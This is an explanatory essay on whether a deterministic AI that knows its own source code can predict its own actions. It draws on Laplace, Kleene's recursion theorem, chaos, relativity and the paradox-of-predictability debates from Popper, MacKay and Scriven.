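# Whether a Deterministic AI That Knows Its Own Source Code Can Predict Its Own Actions

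## Determinism, prediction and knowing one's own code

A computer program is deterministic if its code, memory contents and input together allow only one next state, so running it twice from the same memory with the same input produces the same behavior. Having a complete copy of its own source code does not guarantee that a deterministic AI can predict everything it will do, although a good deal of self-prediction is still possible. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists found several separate reasons for this limit at different times, mostly without AI in mind. Self-prediction here means that a system correctly states its own future action before settling on it, which excludes reporting a decision it has already reached.

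### Determinism in a universe and in a program

Philosophers usually define determinism for the world as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, the world is deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with natural law, fixes everything that happens afterward. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, write the same idea as an equation, Uₜ = f(U₀). Here U₀ is the complete state of the universe at the start, and the law-like function f gives exactly one state Uₜ for any later time t.

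Whether our universe is deterministic is still disputed. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) argues that it is deterministic at neither the quantum nor the classical level. A program can be deterministic either way, as long as the hardware works correctly. Alan Turing (1950) described a small example, a wheel with three positions that makes a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still. A lamp lights up in one of the positions. The next position depends only on the present position and the lever, so a short table can describe the whole machine. Anyone who has the table, the starting position and a list of what the lever will do can work out the wheel's entire future. The computer then running at Manchester was the same type of machine, but had about 2^165,000 possible states instead of three.

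### Laplace's claim

The classic statement linking determinism to prediction comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *Essay on probabilities*, he imagined an intelligence that knew, at a single instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and that could analyse all this data. One formula would give it the motions of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom, and for it "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers called this intelligence Laplace's demon. Laplace adds that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from it.

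Many readers dropped that qualification. In *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, Suppes (1993) complains that philosophers seldom distinguish determinism from predictability. As a typical example, he quotes A. J. Ayer's statement that determinism means one could predict the future if one knew enough about the past. *Mind, Matter, and Freedom in Quantum Mechanics and the de Broglie-Bohm Theory* (2025) gives a more careful formulation, in which determinism implies predictability in principle, given the exact initial state, but implies nothing about prediction in practice. A failure to predict an event is therefore no evidence that the event was undetermined.

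But calling something predictable "in principle" is still too vague, because it doesn't specify what makes the prediction or under what conditions. These details matter more than usual when a system predicts itself.

### What "predictable" leaves out

A predictor can be outside the world it predicts or embedded in it. An outside predictor cannot affect that world, whereas an embedded predictor's prediction is itself an event in the world, with causes and effects like any other. Laplace's intelligence makes sense as an outside predictor, but every human being and every computer is embedded.

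Rummens and Cuypers show why being part of the universe it predicts changes the problem even for a predictor with unlimited knowledge and computing power. Suppose the laws and the initial state fix some action A. An outside observer makes a forecast, Q. Q is not an event in that universe, so the observer can work out A and set Q equal to it. An embedded forecast, P, is a physical event in the universe, such as ink on a slip of paper, so the same laws and initial state fix it too. The forecast succeeds only if P equals A, which is a further condition on two quantities that are already fixed. P may well equal A, but determinism alone does not guarantee it.

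In ordinary science, predicting a system often has a negligible effect on it. Calculating Jupiter's orbit exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the planet, which the astronomer can ignore. But when an AI predicts itself, the predictor and the predicted system are the same machine, so the work of prediction is part of the run being predicted.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the same contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller, and he can hold the entire game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, and such a model would have to include her own choice.

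Prediction also depends on the information the predictor starts from. Under determinism, only the complete state is guaranteed to fix what happens next, and that state can be very large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who stays outdoors a little longer because she notices Sirius, a blue star. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not fix what she would do, because the starlight was still outside it. *On Causality and Predictivity* (2026) concludes more generally that an observer inside a deterministic universe cannot be certain of an outcome, because something unseen may arrive and disturb it.

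Imprecise information can be nearly as bad for prediction as missing information. Suppes gives the example of a simple rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. In binary, each step removes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place to the left, so a forecaster who knows the starting number to twenty binary digits knows nothing about the result after twenty steps. Digital machines mostly avoid this problem. Turing pointed out that small errors do not grow in a machine with sharply separate states, which makes predicting it "rather nearer to practicability" than predicting Laplace's universe. He also gave an example of how much depends on having the code. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. Predicting its replies is routine for someone who has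 the program text, but Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies alone to predict its answer to an untried number.

Rummens and Cuypers also require a prediction to exist at a definite time before the action, with a real gap between the two. Without this rule, a system could count as predicting an action even if it waited until the other system no longer had time to react and then announced the result.

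A prediction can be nearly certain without being exact. A thousand flips of a fair coin can come out in 2^1000 different orders, and nobody can say which order will occur, but it is close to certain that about half the flips will be heads. *Actual Physics, Observation, and Quantum Theory* (2025) describes much of physics this way, as giving up the exact detail of Laplace's demon in return for near-certainty about statistical quantities. Programs can do the same. A chess program may be unable to predict which move it will play in an hour but still predict with certainty that the move will be legal.

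Last, it matters whether the prediction is revealed, meaning that it reaches the system before the system acts. In Rummens and Cuypers's example, a person about to vote in a referendum finds out how someone expects them to vote. The prediction is now one of the influences on the vote, and it may make itself true, change nothing, or make itself false. It always makes itself false with a contrary device, a machine designed to do the opposite of any prediction it receives. Self-predictions are normally revealed, because the prediction is already inside the system that will act, and only a deliberate partition could keep it from the part that decides.

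These distinctions greatly weaken the claim that a deterministic system is a predictable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that, for finite agents in the world, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all", meaning that neither entails the other. Knowing the rules can still help, since someone watching Turing's wheel can use its table to predict what it will do next.

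### How a program can contain its own source code

It seems that a program can't contain a full copy of its own text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 11* illustrates this worry with factories. A factory that makes cars has to be more complicated than a car, since it needs the instructions for the car plus all the tools. By the same reasoning, a factory that makes copies of itself would have to be more complicated than itself.

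The way out is to store a recipe for the text instead of the text. In English, take an instruction to write a phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks, and apply it to the words of that same instruction. Whoever carries it out ends up writing the instruction they started with. Programmers call a program that does this a quine. Here is one in the language Python:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
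```

The part in quotation marks is a template with a gap marked `%r`. The final command fills the gap with the template's own text, including the quotation marks, and prints the result, which exactly matches the line above. The program avoids infinite nesting by using the template twice, once as the pattern to print and once as the text to insert into it.

The general result behind programs that print their own text is Kleene's second recursion theorem, which the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. He stated and proved it in the last two lines of a section of a short paper (Moschovakis, 2010, *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*). The theorem says that for any program T that takes two inputs, a program text and some data, there is a program R that takes only the data and behaves exactly as T would if given R's text along with the data. So if a programmer can describe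 a job that uses some program's text, there is a program that does that job on its own text.

The proof uses a routine S that takes a two-input program p and a value y, and returns the text of a one-input program, S(p, y), which is p with its first input fixed as y. Let e be the program that, on inputs t and x, computes S(t, t) and then runs T on S(t, t) and x. Let R be S(e, e). Running R on x means running e on the inputs e and x, by the definition of S. That in turn means running T on S(e, e) and x, by the definition of e. Since S(e, e) is R, T receives the text of R, which proves the theorem.

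In practice, as MIT OpenCourseWare teaches, a programmer may include the command "compute your own description" in any program. The program can then search its own text, simulate it, or look for proofs about it. Demski and Garrabrant use the same device in a model where the agent and its universe are two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code.

The theorem gives a program its own code, but the program's behaviour also depends on its memory and on input from outside. Nor does the theorem show that any existing AI has this access to itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use it to construct a program that simulates its own source code inside a virtual machine. They add that a language model would need a description of its parameters (the numbers set by training) and of the machinery that runs them, and they find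 no evidence that current models have such a complete description. An AI with full knowledge of its own code is, for now, an idealisation. If even that AI cannot always predict its own actions, lack of access to its code is not the only obstacle to self-prediction.

### Running, simulating and proving

An AI can also know its code without knowing everything that follows from it. Turing said philosophers and mathematicians are particularly prone to the fallacy of assuming that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He said machines often surprised him, mainly because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. Alexei is exempt because he is assumed to have the whole game in his head. Everyone else faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has.

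There are three ways to find out what a program does from its text. One can run it, in which case it takes the action. One can simulate it, working through its steps to find the action without taking it. Turing observed that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine in this way. One can also prove something about the program by reasoning from its text without going through its steps. A proof, if one exists, can cover every input, while a simulation gives the result for only one.

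A toy agent shows the difference between running a program, simulating it and proving something about it. Each morning the agent reads a sensor that gives a whole number from 0 to 100. Its code tells it to take the umbrella if the reading is above 40 and to leave it at home otherwise. Running the agent on a reading of 57 makes it pick up the umbrella. Simulating it on 57 means comparing 57 with 40 and noting the answer. Proving something about it means working out from the code that all sixty readings from 41 to 100 lead to the umbrella and the other forty-one do not. This proof establishes the agent's policy, which is the whole rule from possible inputs to actions, rather than just its action on a given day. By the recursion theorem, a programmer can extend the agent so that it obtains its own source code and proves its policy for itself.

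Four questions determine whether this agent can say on Monday if it will carry an umbrella on Tuesday. The evidence below is organised by question.

Does the agent know its future inputs? It may have proved its whole policy and still have no idea what Tuesday's reading will be.

The agent as described ignores all forecasts, including its own, so predicting its action does not change what it does. If a programmer makes the forecast one of the agent's inputs, the forecast is correct only if it matches what the agent does after reacting to it.

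Whether the AI can predict its action also depends on whether it has time to compute it. Comparing a number with 40 takes almost no time. But if the code ran a day-long weather simulation before deciding, predicting the AI's action within an hour would require a shortcut, which may not exist.

The agent may not be able to predict its choice before making it. If its only way to find out what it will do is to take the reading and compare it with 40, it has arguably already decided by the time it has the answer.

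## Inputs and circumstances that the code does not contain

An agent's source code settles what the agent would do in any situation, but it leaves open which situation will come about. For a deterministic agent, the action is a function of three things:

action = F(code, memory, input)

A similar function gives the memory that the agent carries into its next step:

next memory = G(code, memory, input)

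Someone who has only the code knows the agent's policy, but also needs its current memory and input to work out its action. If they know the starting memory, they can work out every later memory from the inputs. Course notes from LMU therefore define an agent's behaviour as a function from the sequence of inputs so far to an action. The notes describe the agent's implementation as a program together with the hardware that runs it. Neither formula above includes the hardware, because both assume that it runs the code correctly.

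### The umbrella agent on Monday

The umbrella agent takes the umbrella whenever its sensor reads above 40. Suppose that on Monday it treats all 101 possible readings for Tuesday as equally likely. It would take the umbrella at 60 of those readings, so it should put the probability of taking it at 60/101, or about 60 per cent. If it forecasts "umbrella" every day on this basis, it will be wrong about two days in five. Studying its own code for longer won't improve the forecast, because the code contains no information about the weather.

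Information about the reading helps even if it is inexact. If a weather service promises a reading between 70 and 90, the agent can be certain that it will take the umbrella, although it doesn't know which of the 21 possible readings will occur. If the service promises a reading between 35 and 55, 15 of the 21 possible readings are above 40, so the chance is 71 per cent. The two forecasts are equally precise, but the second leaves the action open because its range contains the threshold. An agent needs to know its future inputs only as finely as its code distinguishes between them, so it can sometimes prove what it will do for every input that leads to a given branch.

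### Learning from evidence that has not arrived

Now suppose the agent can learn. It keeps its threshold in memory, starting at 40. Each evening it checks whether it rained, then lowers the threshold by one after a wet day or raises it by one after a dry day. The reading at which the agent picks up the umbrella therefore changes from day to day, even though the code stays the same.

After 20 days, the agent has made 20 yes-or-no observations, which have 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Each further day doubles that number. An agent that stored each day's weather separately would have a different memory state for each sequence, and its code could make it act differently in each state.

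The umbrella agent is easier to predict than that, because its threshold depends only on how many of the 20 days were wet and must be one of the 21 even numbers from 20 to 60. So the agent can prove at the start that on day 21 it will take the umbrella if the reading is above 60 and leave it at home if the reading is 20 or lower. For the forty readings in between, its action depends on weather that hasn't happened yet. It can still give probabilities. If each day has an independent 50 per cent chance of rain, the threshold has about a 96 per cent chance of ending up in the range from 32 to 48.

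The agent can't avoid this uncertainty by working out in advance what it will learn. If it could predict every observation with certainty, the observations would teach it nothing. Many agents' actions also affect what they observe later, which makes their inputs harder to predict. If a robot leaves its umbrella at home, gets soaked and goes back early, it will see different things that afternoon than if it had taken the umbrella. To predict its inputs, such an agent must predict its actions and their effects on its surroundings. According to LMU's notes, an agent that knows what action it is performing may not know the action's effects.

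### How small errors grow

An agent could try to calculate its future inputs from measurements of the world. For many systems this works only for a short time, because two almost identical starting states soon develop into very different ones (sensitive dependence on initial conditions). Such systems are called chaotic, and they can be fully deterministic.

Suppose a forecaster measures some quantity between 0 and 1 with an error of one part in ten billion, and the error doubles at every step. After n steps, the error is 2^n divided by ten billion. That is about one part in ten million after 10 steps, one part in ten thousand after 20, and a tenth of the whole range after 30. After 33 steps the error is 0.86, so the forecast is worthless.

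More accurate measurements extend a forecast only slightly. One more decimal digit makes the starting error ten times smaller, but the error doubles at each step, so it grows tenfold again in about 3.3 steps. Forecasting 66 steps ahead instead of 33 requires a measurement about ten billion times more accurate. Suppes uses the term "predictability horizon" for the time after which solutions that start too close together to tell apart have moved far apart.

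Simple systems can be chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a frictionless billiard table with a rounded obstacle on it. Two shots in almost the same direction stay close together while they bounce off the straight walls, but each bounce off the obstacle magnifies the difference between them. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found chaos in a three-equation model of heated fluid. According to Suppes, the model oscillates irregularly, apparently forever, at some settings, while at others it behaves chaotically for a long time and then settles down.

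Suppes also describes a system that can follow any random sequence. Two equal bodies orbit each other, while a third, too light to affect them, moves up and down along a line through the centre of their orbit. An observer records the time between successive crossings of the orbital plane, rounded down to a whole number. If the orbit is slightly elongated, then for every sequence of whole numbers above a certain minimum, there is a starting state that produces it. Two of these numbers can stand for heads and tails, so any series of coin flips can be reproduced by some starting state. The laws determine the whole series from the starting state, but an observer who knows that state to a limited number of digits can predict only the beginning of the series.

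For the umbrella agent, the chaotic system is the atmosphere. Vastola (2020) reports in *Can Brazilian butterfly flaps destroy the universe?* that researchers think nobody could predict the weather more than a few weeks ahead, even with the best possible instruments and model. The agent might forecast Tuesday's reading to within a few points. For a day three months away, it has little more than seasonal averages to use, so its forecast of its own action falls back to about 60 per cent.

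Vastola notes that an error in the wave function, the quantum description of a system, doesn't grow over time, because the equation governing it is linear. But a predictor made of matter can't observe the wave function. It has to measure things like positions, and one measurement can strongly affect the results of later ones.

Chaos limits the agent's self-prediction only through inputs from the physical world, because even a program that applies a chaotic rule to a stored number produces the same sequence every time.

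### Why a list of facts is never enough

Even perfect measurements would not be enough to predict an action, because other events could prevent it and nobody can list them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer when the football comes on. The start of the game seems sufficient to get him there, but it isn't if a million-ton asteroid is about to hit his house, or if his phone is about to ring with tragic news.

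Ismael (2019) turned this familiar point into an argument about determinism itself in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. In a universe that obeys Newton's laws, let C be all the events up to some time t, and let e be an event a fraction of a second later. C fixes e only if every solution of Newton's equations that contains C also contains e. But some solutions contain C without e, because they include something outside C that changes the forces acting at e.

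So C fixes e only with the extra premise that nothing exists besides what is in C. An agent inside the universe can't get this premise by observation. It learns from each observation about something that exists, and it could go on collecting such facts forever without learning that it had them all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an object that a list of circumstances could leave out. Newton's laws set no maximum speed, and Xia showed in 1992 that the gravity of five bodies can throw an object infinitely far away in a finite time. The laws also allow the same motion in reverse, so an object could arrive from infinity without having been anywhere in space beforehand. Determinism fails in a universe with such a "space invader".

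Ismael's argument is compatible with determinism, because determinism concerns the complete state of the world. She notes that Laplace was careful to require that his intelligence know the position of every item in nature. Her argument rules out certainty based on a long but possibly incomplete list of such items, but not high confidence. An astronomer can predict an eclipse without first proving that no unknown star is on its way, and the umbrella agent would be misled only by an unseen influence strong enough to push the reading across its threshold.

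### What light has not yet delivered

Special relativity limits what an agent must know to predict an event e, because nothing travels faster than light. Only events in e's past light cone, those close enough for light from them to have reached e in time, can affect it. Together, the events in that cone, or in any complete slice through it, fix e. But an agent that predicts e in advance is at an earlier point, and its smaller past light cone leaves out some of those events.

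Suppose the umbrella agent makes its forecast at noon on Monday for noon on Tuesday. When it makes the forecast, it can have information about what was happening at 11 a.m. on Monday only within one light-hour of itself. But anything happening at 11 a.m. within 25 light-hours could affect it by noon on Tuesday. The outcome therefore depends on a region with 15,625 times the volume of the one the agent can know about. Choosing an earlier moment than 11 a.m. doesn't help, because the larger region always extends 24 light-hours further in every direction. Even for a forecast one second ahead, the agent can't have information about a surrounding shell 300,000 kilometres thick. Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, concludes that an agent with complete microscopic knowledge of its past light cone would still face indefinitely many futures that the laws allow.

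Braddon-Mitchell and Miller (2023), in *On Explaining Temporally Asymmetric Experiences*, accept this limit and illustrate it with a science fiction story by Larry Niven. A traveller with faster-than-light technology discovers that the core of the galaxy has exploded and that deadly radiation is heading for Earth. Astronomers on Earth will see a normal sky until the radiation arrives, because any visible warning travels no faster than the radiation.

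But Braddon-Mitchell and Miller doubt that the limit explains much about why people experience the future as open. They think practical obstacles are enough, since nobody has the senses, storage or computing power to use even the microscopic data available in their own past light cone. This seems right for most forecasts by an AI too. The umbrella agent is far more likely to fail to predict its weather sensor's reading because of ordinary clouds than because of something arriving at the speed of light.

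In *Author Response to Commentaries*, Ismael (2025) says she brought in relativity for a narrower purpose, to rebut the idea that the past already fixes the future and people just don't know how. She argues that no one's past light cone contains a complete state of the world that would fix the future. She doesn't object to ordinary prediction by bystanders who don't interfere, and says her husband can predict what she will order in a restaurant.

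Ismael's view of the missing events is more controversial. If an event is too far away for light to connect it with the agent's present, it has no objective place in the agent's past or future, because observers can correctly disagree about which came first. Ismael infers that such events aren't yet fixed from the agent's standpoint, and that information about the total state of the universe is really information from the future. In *Rethinking Time and Determinism*, she adds that someone looking back from their eightieth birthday could in principle identify a state of the world at their birth that fixed every outside influence on their life, though nobody could have had that information when they were born.

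The umbrella agent's forecast is equally uncertain whether the missing events have already happened out of its sight or are not yet fixed, so the agent doesn't need to know which is the case.

### Three meanings of determinism

Ismael's 2019 paper separates three claims that people often run together under the name of determinism.

- Local microdeterminism: the behaviour of an open system, meaning one that outside influences can reach, is a function of its initial state and those influences.
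- Causal determinism: earlier events necessitate every event, where "earlier" means earlier by some definite interval.
- Laplacean determinism: the state of the whole universe across all of space at one moment completely determines its future.

According to Ismael, local microdeterminism entails Laplacean determinism, and both hold in standard classical theories such as Newtonian mechanics. Causal determinism doesn't follow from local microdeterminism and is false in those theories, because something outside the earlier events could always affect what happens.

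The universe as a whole could be deterministic even though the past of each thing in it doesn't fix what that thing will do. *Rethinking Time and Determinism* explains this with an analogy to energy. If no local process creates or destroys energy, the universe's total energy stays constant, because there is no outside source of energy. Similarly, if two systems with the same past can differ later only because of different outside influences, the universe's past allows only one future, because nothing outside the universe can influence it.

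A deterministic program fits the definition of local microdeterminism. Its action depends partly on input from outside the program. To expect an AI to predict its actions from its code and its past alone is to assume causal determinism, which even a clockwork universe doesn't guarantee.

### Closing the system

If outside influences cause the problem, removing them should solve it. Suppose a programmer runs the learning version of the umbrella agent in a simulation and gives it a file with the sensor reading and the weather for each of the next 30 days. The program receives no other input.

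The agent can now work out what it will do on day 21. The file lists 12 wet days and 8 dry ones before then, so the threshold will be 40 + 8 − 12 = 36. The reading for day 21 is 38, so the agent will take the umbrella. With its original threshold of 40, it would have left the umbrella at home. The file leaves only one of the 1,048,576 possible histories, so the prediction is now certain instead of 60 per cent. Chaos does not affect it, because the file gives each reading exactly. The premise that nothing else exists is true of the simulation because the programmer built it that way, whereas no one can establish it for the universe by observation.

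Real computers are harder to isolate from outside inputs than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a computer starts up in exactly the same way each time if nobody has changed any files, it has no antivirus software, the owner has reset the date, and so on. These conditions are all inputs, though people may not think of them that way. So are the arrival time of a network message and the seed of a random number generator. Even coin flips come out the same every time if an experimenter controls the starting conditions precisely enough and prevents interference. A program that seems unpredictable may just have an input that nobody has listed.

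The hardware can also fail. The encyclopedia's computer, for example, repeats itself only until its hard drive breaks. Source code describes what a machine does when it works correctly, so reasoning about the code can't show that the machine will keep working. Suppose a processor makes an error once in every 10^15 steps on average. A run of 10^12 steps then has about one chance in a thousand of containing an error, and even a flawless proof about the code would leave that much doubt about the action. Engineers can make the chance much smaller, for example by running several copies and comparing the results, but they can't make it zero. Heat, power cuts and stray radiation can all affect a computer, so the program on it is a closed system only as long as the hardware keeps them from interfering.

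With reliable hardware and a complete list of inputs, this kind of uncertainty disappears. If the agent still can't predict itself, something other than missing information about its circumstances must be the cause. Ismael points out that a prediction can interfere with the event it predicts, so the predictor may fail even if it knows every fact about the past.

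## Machines that do the opposite of what is predicted

It is easy to build a deterministic machine that makes every prediction it receives come out false. Ismael describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will come on, and the box turns on the other one. In Python, two lines are enough for a similar contrary device:

```
prediction = input("Will I print 0 or 1? ")
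print("1" if prediction == "0" else "0")
```

The program uses no random numbers, and anyone who reads it knows how it responds to every input. Still, nobody can type in a correct prediction. Knowing more about the past or using a faster computer doesn't help. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

### An equation with no solution

Rummens and Cuypers reduce the paradox to a few symbols. A predictor writes down a number P, either 0 or 1. A second system reads it and some time later performs an action A, which is also either 0 or 1. The predictor succeeds if

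P = A

But the second system is a contrary device, so

A = not-P

The device does 1 if the predictor writes 0, and 0 if the predictor writes 1. A correct prediction P would therefore have to satisfy P = not-P, which neither number does.

Earlier arguments for unpredictability usually described an event that a predictor with limited powers could not predict. Rummens and Cuypers give their predictor perfect information about the starting conditions and unlimited computing power, and it still cannot predict what the device will do.

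Rummens and Cuypers add a default to show that the device's action is still determined when the equation has no solution. If the predictor can't find a solution, it writes 0, and the device then does 1. The laws and the initial state fix both events, and everyone, including the predictor, can work them out. But the predictor can't use this knowledge to write a correct prediction, because if it wrote 1, the device would do 0. An outside predictor can forecast 1 and be right, because the device never receives its forecast.

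Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, adds that the embedded predictor may hold the correct prediction in its memory. It may have worked out that A will be 1, but revealing this to the device would make the prediction false. The prediction could remain correct if it were hidden from the device until the device had acted. The paradox therefore limits what a predictor can correctly announce to the device, which may be less than what it can correctly predict.

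### Three equations for two unknowns

Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between the two predictors by counting equations. The initial state of the universe, U₀, fixes both the written prediction and the action, through two functions g and h:

P = g(U₀)

A = h(U₀)

An outside predictor's forecast, P\*, is a third unknown, so the requirement P\* = A determines its value. The embedded predictor must instead satisfy P = A, which gives three equations in two unknowns, so there may be no solution. In the default case, g gives 0 and h gives 1, so P = A fails.

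The trouble is easiest to see when the action depends on the prediction, so that A = f(P) for some reaction rule f. A revealed prediction is then correct only if P = f(P). A value that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, meaning a prediction that stays true after the system has reacted to it. With two possible actions there are only four reaction rules:

| Reaction rule | Action if P = 0 | Action if P = 1 | Correct revealed predictions |
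|---|---|---|---|
| Always do 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always do 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do what the prediction says | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Do the opposite | 1 | 0 | none |

Rummens and Cuypers contrast the contrary device with the obedient rule in the third row. The prediction affects both machines equally strongly, but it always comes true with the obedient machine and never with the contrary one. They consider the obedient machine an exception and expect equations of the form P = f(P) to generally have no solution.

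Counting the rules doesn't support that expectation. Three of the four rules in the table have a fixed point. With n possible actions there are n^n rules, of which (n − 1)^n have no fixed point. Their share is 30 per cent for three actions and 35 per cent for ten, and it never rises above 37 per cent. Real systems needn't follow all rules equally often, so the count is weak evidence of how common contrary behaviour is. But it does show that a prediction can influence an action without making itself false.

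Rummens and Cuypers also suspect that the problem is widespread, because gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range and so every predictor has some effect on what it predicts. But a very weak influence will almost never change a choice between two actions. When the choice stays the same, the system follows one of the first two rules in the table, so a correct revealed prediction exists.

### Popper, MacKay and the brain that hears its own forecast

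The debate goes back to 1950, when the philosopher Karl Popper argued that prediction has limits even in classical physics. According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper wanted to show that the universe is indeterministic, not just that some events are hard to predict. In two of his three arguments, which concern capacity, Popper claimed that a physical predictor can't describe its own act of describing and can't hold enough information about itself.

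Popper's other argument relies on Kurt Gödel's proof that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer to predict whether, at some later time, it would be able to tell if the information it then held was consistent. He argued that because the computer can't settle the mathematical question of consistency, it can't settle the physical question of what it will answer either. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the computer doesn't have to attempt the mathematical question. An engineer can make it print an error message whenever it meets such a question, and that message is easy to predict. This refutes Popper's example, but it wouldn't help if the unanswerable question were about the program's own behaviour.

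A simpler observation of Popper's, which has lasted better, is that once a system has information about its predictor, its behaviour depends on the predictor's behaviour. The two then form one larger system, and the predictor has to predict itself. To avoid this, the predictor would need to get information about the other system without affecting it, through what Popper called a "one-way membrane", but no such physical membrane exists.

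The British scientist Donald MacKay applied the idea to human choice in papers from 1960 onwards. Suppose the brain is entirely mechanical, and a computer predicts someone's choice from a full description of their brain, without disturbing it. Onlookers would be right to believe the prediction. But if the chooser came to believe it, the belief would change their brain, and the description would be out of date. MacKay concluded that the chooser is not obliged to accept any such prediction, and that the choice is "logically indeterminate" until the person makes it.

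Takács adapts logic set out by the philosopher John Watkins to the case of Peter, who uses a computer to predict his own decision and reads the result on a screen. Let L be the laws of nature and S the state of Peter's brain. L and S together imply a prediction, P. When Peter reads P, his brain changes to a new state, S′, and L and S′ together imply a new prediction, P′. If he reads P′ too, his brain changes again. Takács infers that Peter's predictions will always lag behind the state of his brain, and that no physical agent can predict its own future decisions with certainty.

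That conclusion doesn't follow, because P′ may be the same as P. If Peter reads that he will have coffee after lunch, his brain changes, but he may well have the coffee anyway. The computer can also start from a description S that includes the screen and the fact that Peter will read it. It then has to find a prediction that will still be true after Peter reads it. For most people deciding whether to have coffee, there probably is one. The argument also has to assume that Peter reacts like a contrary device.

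According to Rummens and Cuypers, MacKay counted a prediction about someone as true only if it would stay true whether or not that person heard and believed it. By that standard, no statement about a future human choice is true, which is the conclusion MacKay wanted to prove. P. T. Landsberg and D. A. Evans objected in 1970 and 1972 that the standard assumes this conclusion.

Suppose someone privately expects the 8:15 train to be half empty, and it is. If the station had announced this, passengers would have crowded onto the train and made the announcement false, but the private expectation was true. MacKay was still right that an onlooker can correctly hold a belief that the chooser couldn't correctly adopt. The same is true in the default case, where nothing is indeterminate.

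Landsberg and Evans also reduced the problem to the equation P = f(P), and pointed out that a computer could easily do the opposite of what is predicted without consciousness or a will. Fifty years later, in *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (2024), Syrakos still considers their analysis the clearest.

### A chooser who works out the prediction

In the versions so far, someone has to give the device a prediction. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, dropped this requirement. His chooser has the same information as the predictor and enough computing power to repeat the predictor's calculation. The chooser works out what the predictor must be expecting and then picks something else.

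Suppose the shared information implies that the chooser will take option m. The chooser has the information, so they can derive this too. They want to avoid being predicted, so they take another option, which means the information implied something false. According to Scriven, the information therefore either contains an error or implies nothing about which option the chooser will take.

Scriven's exact condition for being contrary is that the chooser must value being unpredicted more than the largest difference in value between the options. The chooser doesn't have to like disobedience. For example, a robot that can guard either of two gates might get 10 points for guarding the north gate and 7 for the south gate, plus 5 if it goes where the burglars don't expect it. If the burglars have a forecast of "north", the robot gets 10 points for going north and 12 for going south. If the forecast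 is "south", it gets 7 points for going south and 15 for going north. A robot that maximises its points will therefore do the opposite of any forecast that it knows the burglars have. If surprise adds only 2 points, north is the better choice either way, and a forecast of "north" comes true.

Scriven also considered a third person who watches both the predictor and the chooser. This person seems able to predict everything, since they know that the chooser will do the opposite of what the predictor expects. Scriven replied that the chooser can evade the third person too, if the chooser has the same information. But a chooser with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different predictions at once. If there are two options and someone predicts each, one of the predictions must come true.

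In Scriven's view, the chooser can also defeat statistical forecasts. If the predictor says that the chooser will pick from the first half of the options r per cent of the time, the chooser can do so (100 − r) per cent of the time instead. This makes the forecast wrong unless r is exactly 50.

Rummens and Cuypers find a flaw in what Scriven concludes from his proof. He infers that because the predictor can't derive the choice, the information doesn't imply it. But in a deterministic universe, complete information about the initial state and the laws must imply the choice, even if no one inside the universe can derive it and remain correct. So if the shared information is complete, the impossible part of Scriven's story is the chooser's ability to derive every consequence in time.

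Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, questioned whether the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. Each has to work out what the other will calculate, so how much work each needs to do depends on how much the other does. If each needs at least one more step than the other, and the predictor takes p steps and the chooser takes c, then p must be at least c + 1 and c must be at least p + 1. So p must be at least p + 2, which is impossible. Scriven assumed without argument that some amount of calculation for each would let both finish.

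Without this assumption, Lewis and Richardson grant only that for every predictor, some chooser can evade it. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that a single chooser can evade every possible predictor. Inferring the second from the first is like arguing that because every whole number has a larger one, some whole number is larger than all the rest.

Lewis and Richardson also consider a chooser with no deadline, who waits until the predictor has finished. But if the chooser can wait without limit, so can the predictor. Then either both finish, and Scriven's assumption was true after all, or both calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson don't accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

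This is a good objection to Scriven's version, but it doesn't apply to a device that receives the prediction. The two-line program reads one symbol and prints the other, without having to reconstruct anyone's reasoning. The predictor can revise its prediction any number of times beforehand, because only the symbol it finally enters matters. Speed doesn't matter when the prediction is a cause of the action, which is why Ismael prefers the revealed version.

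### A book that its subject can read

Alvin Goldman suggested in 1968 that in some deterministic universes a person could read a "book of life", a complete and correct account of their own life, without making any of it false.

Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book is possible, but consider it a freak occurrence. Every passage the person reads before acting has to be a fixed point, and determinism doesn't guarantee that any of them will be. If an entry concerns a choice between two actions, and the reader's reaction rule is picked at random from the four in the table, the chance that a correct entry exists is three in four. The chance that correct entries exist for all ten of ten such choices is about 6 per cent, and for a hundred it is less than one in a trillion.

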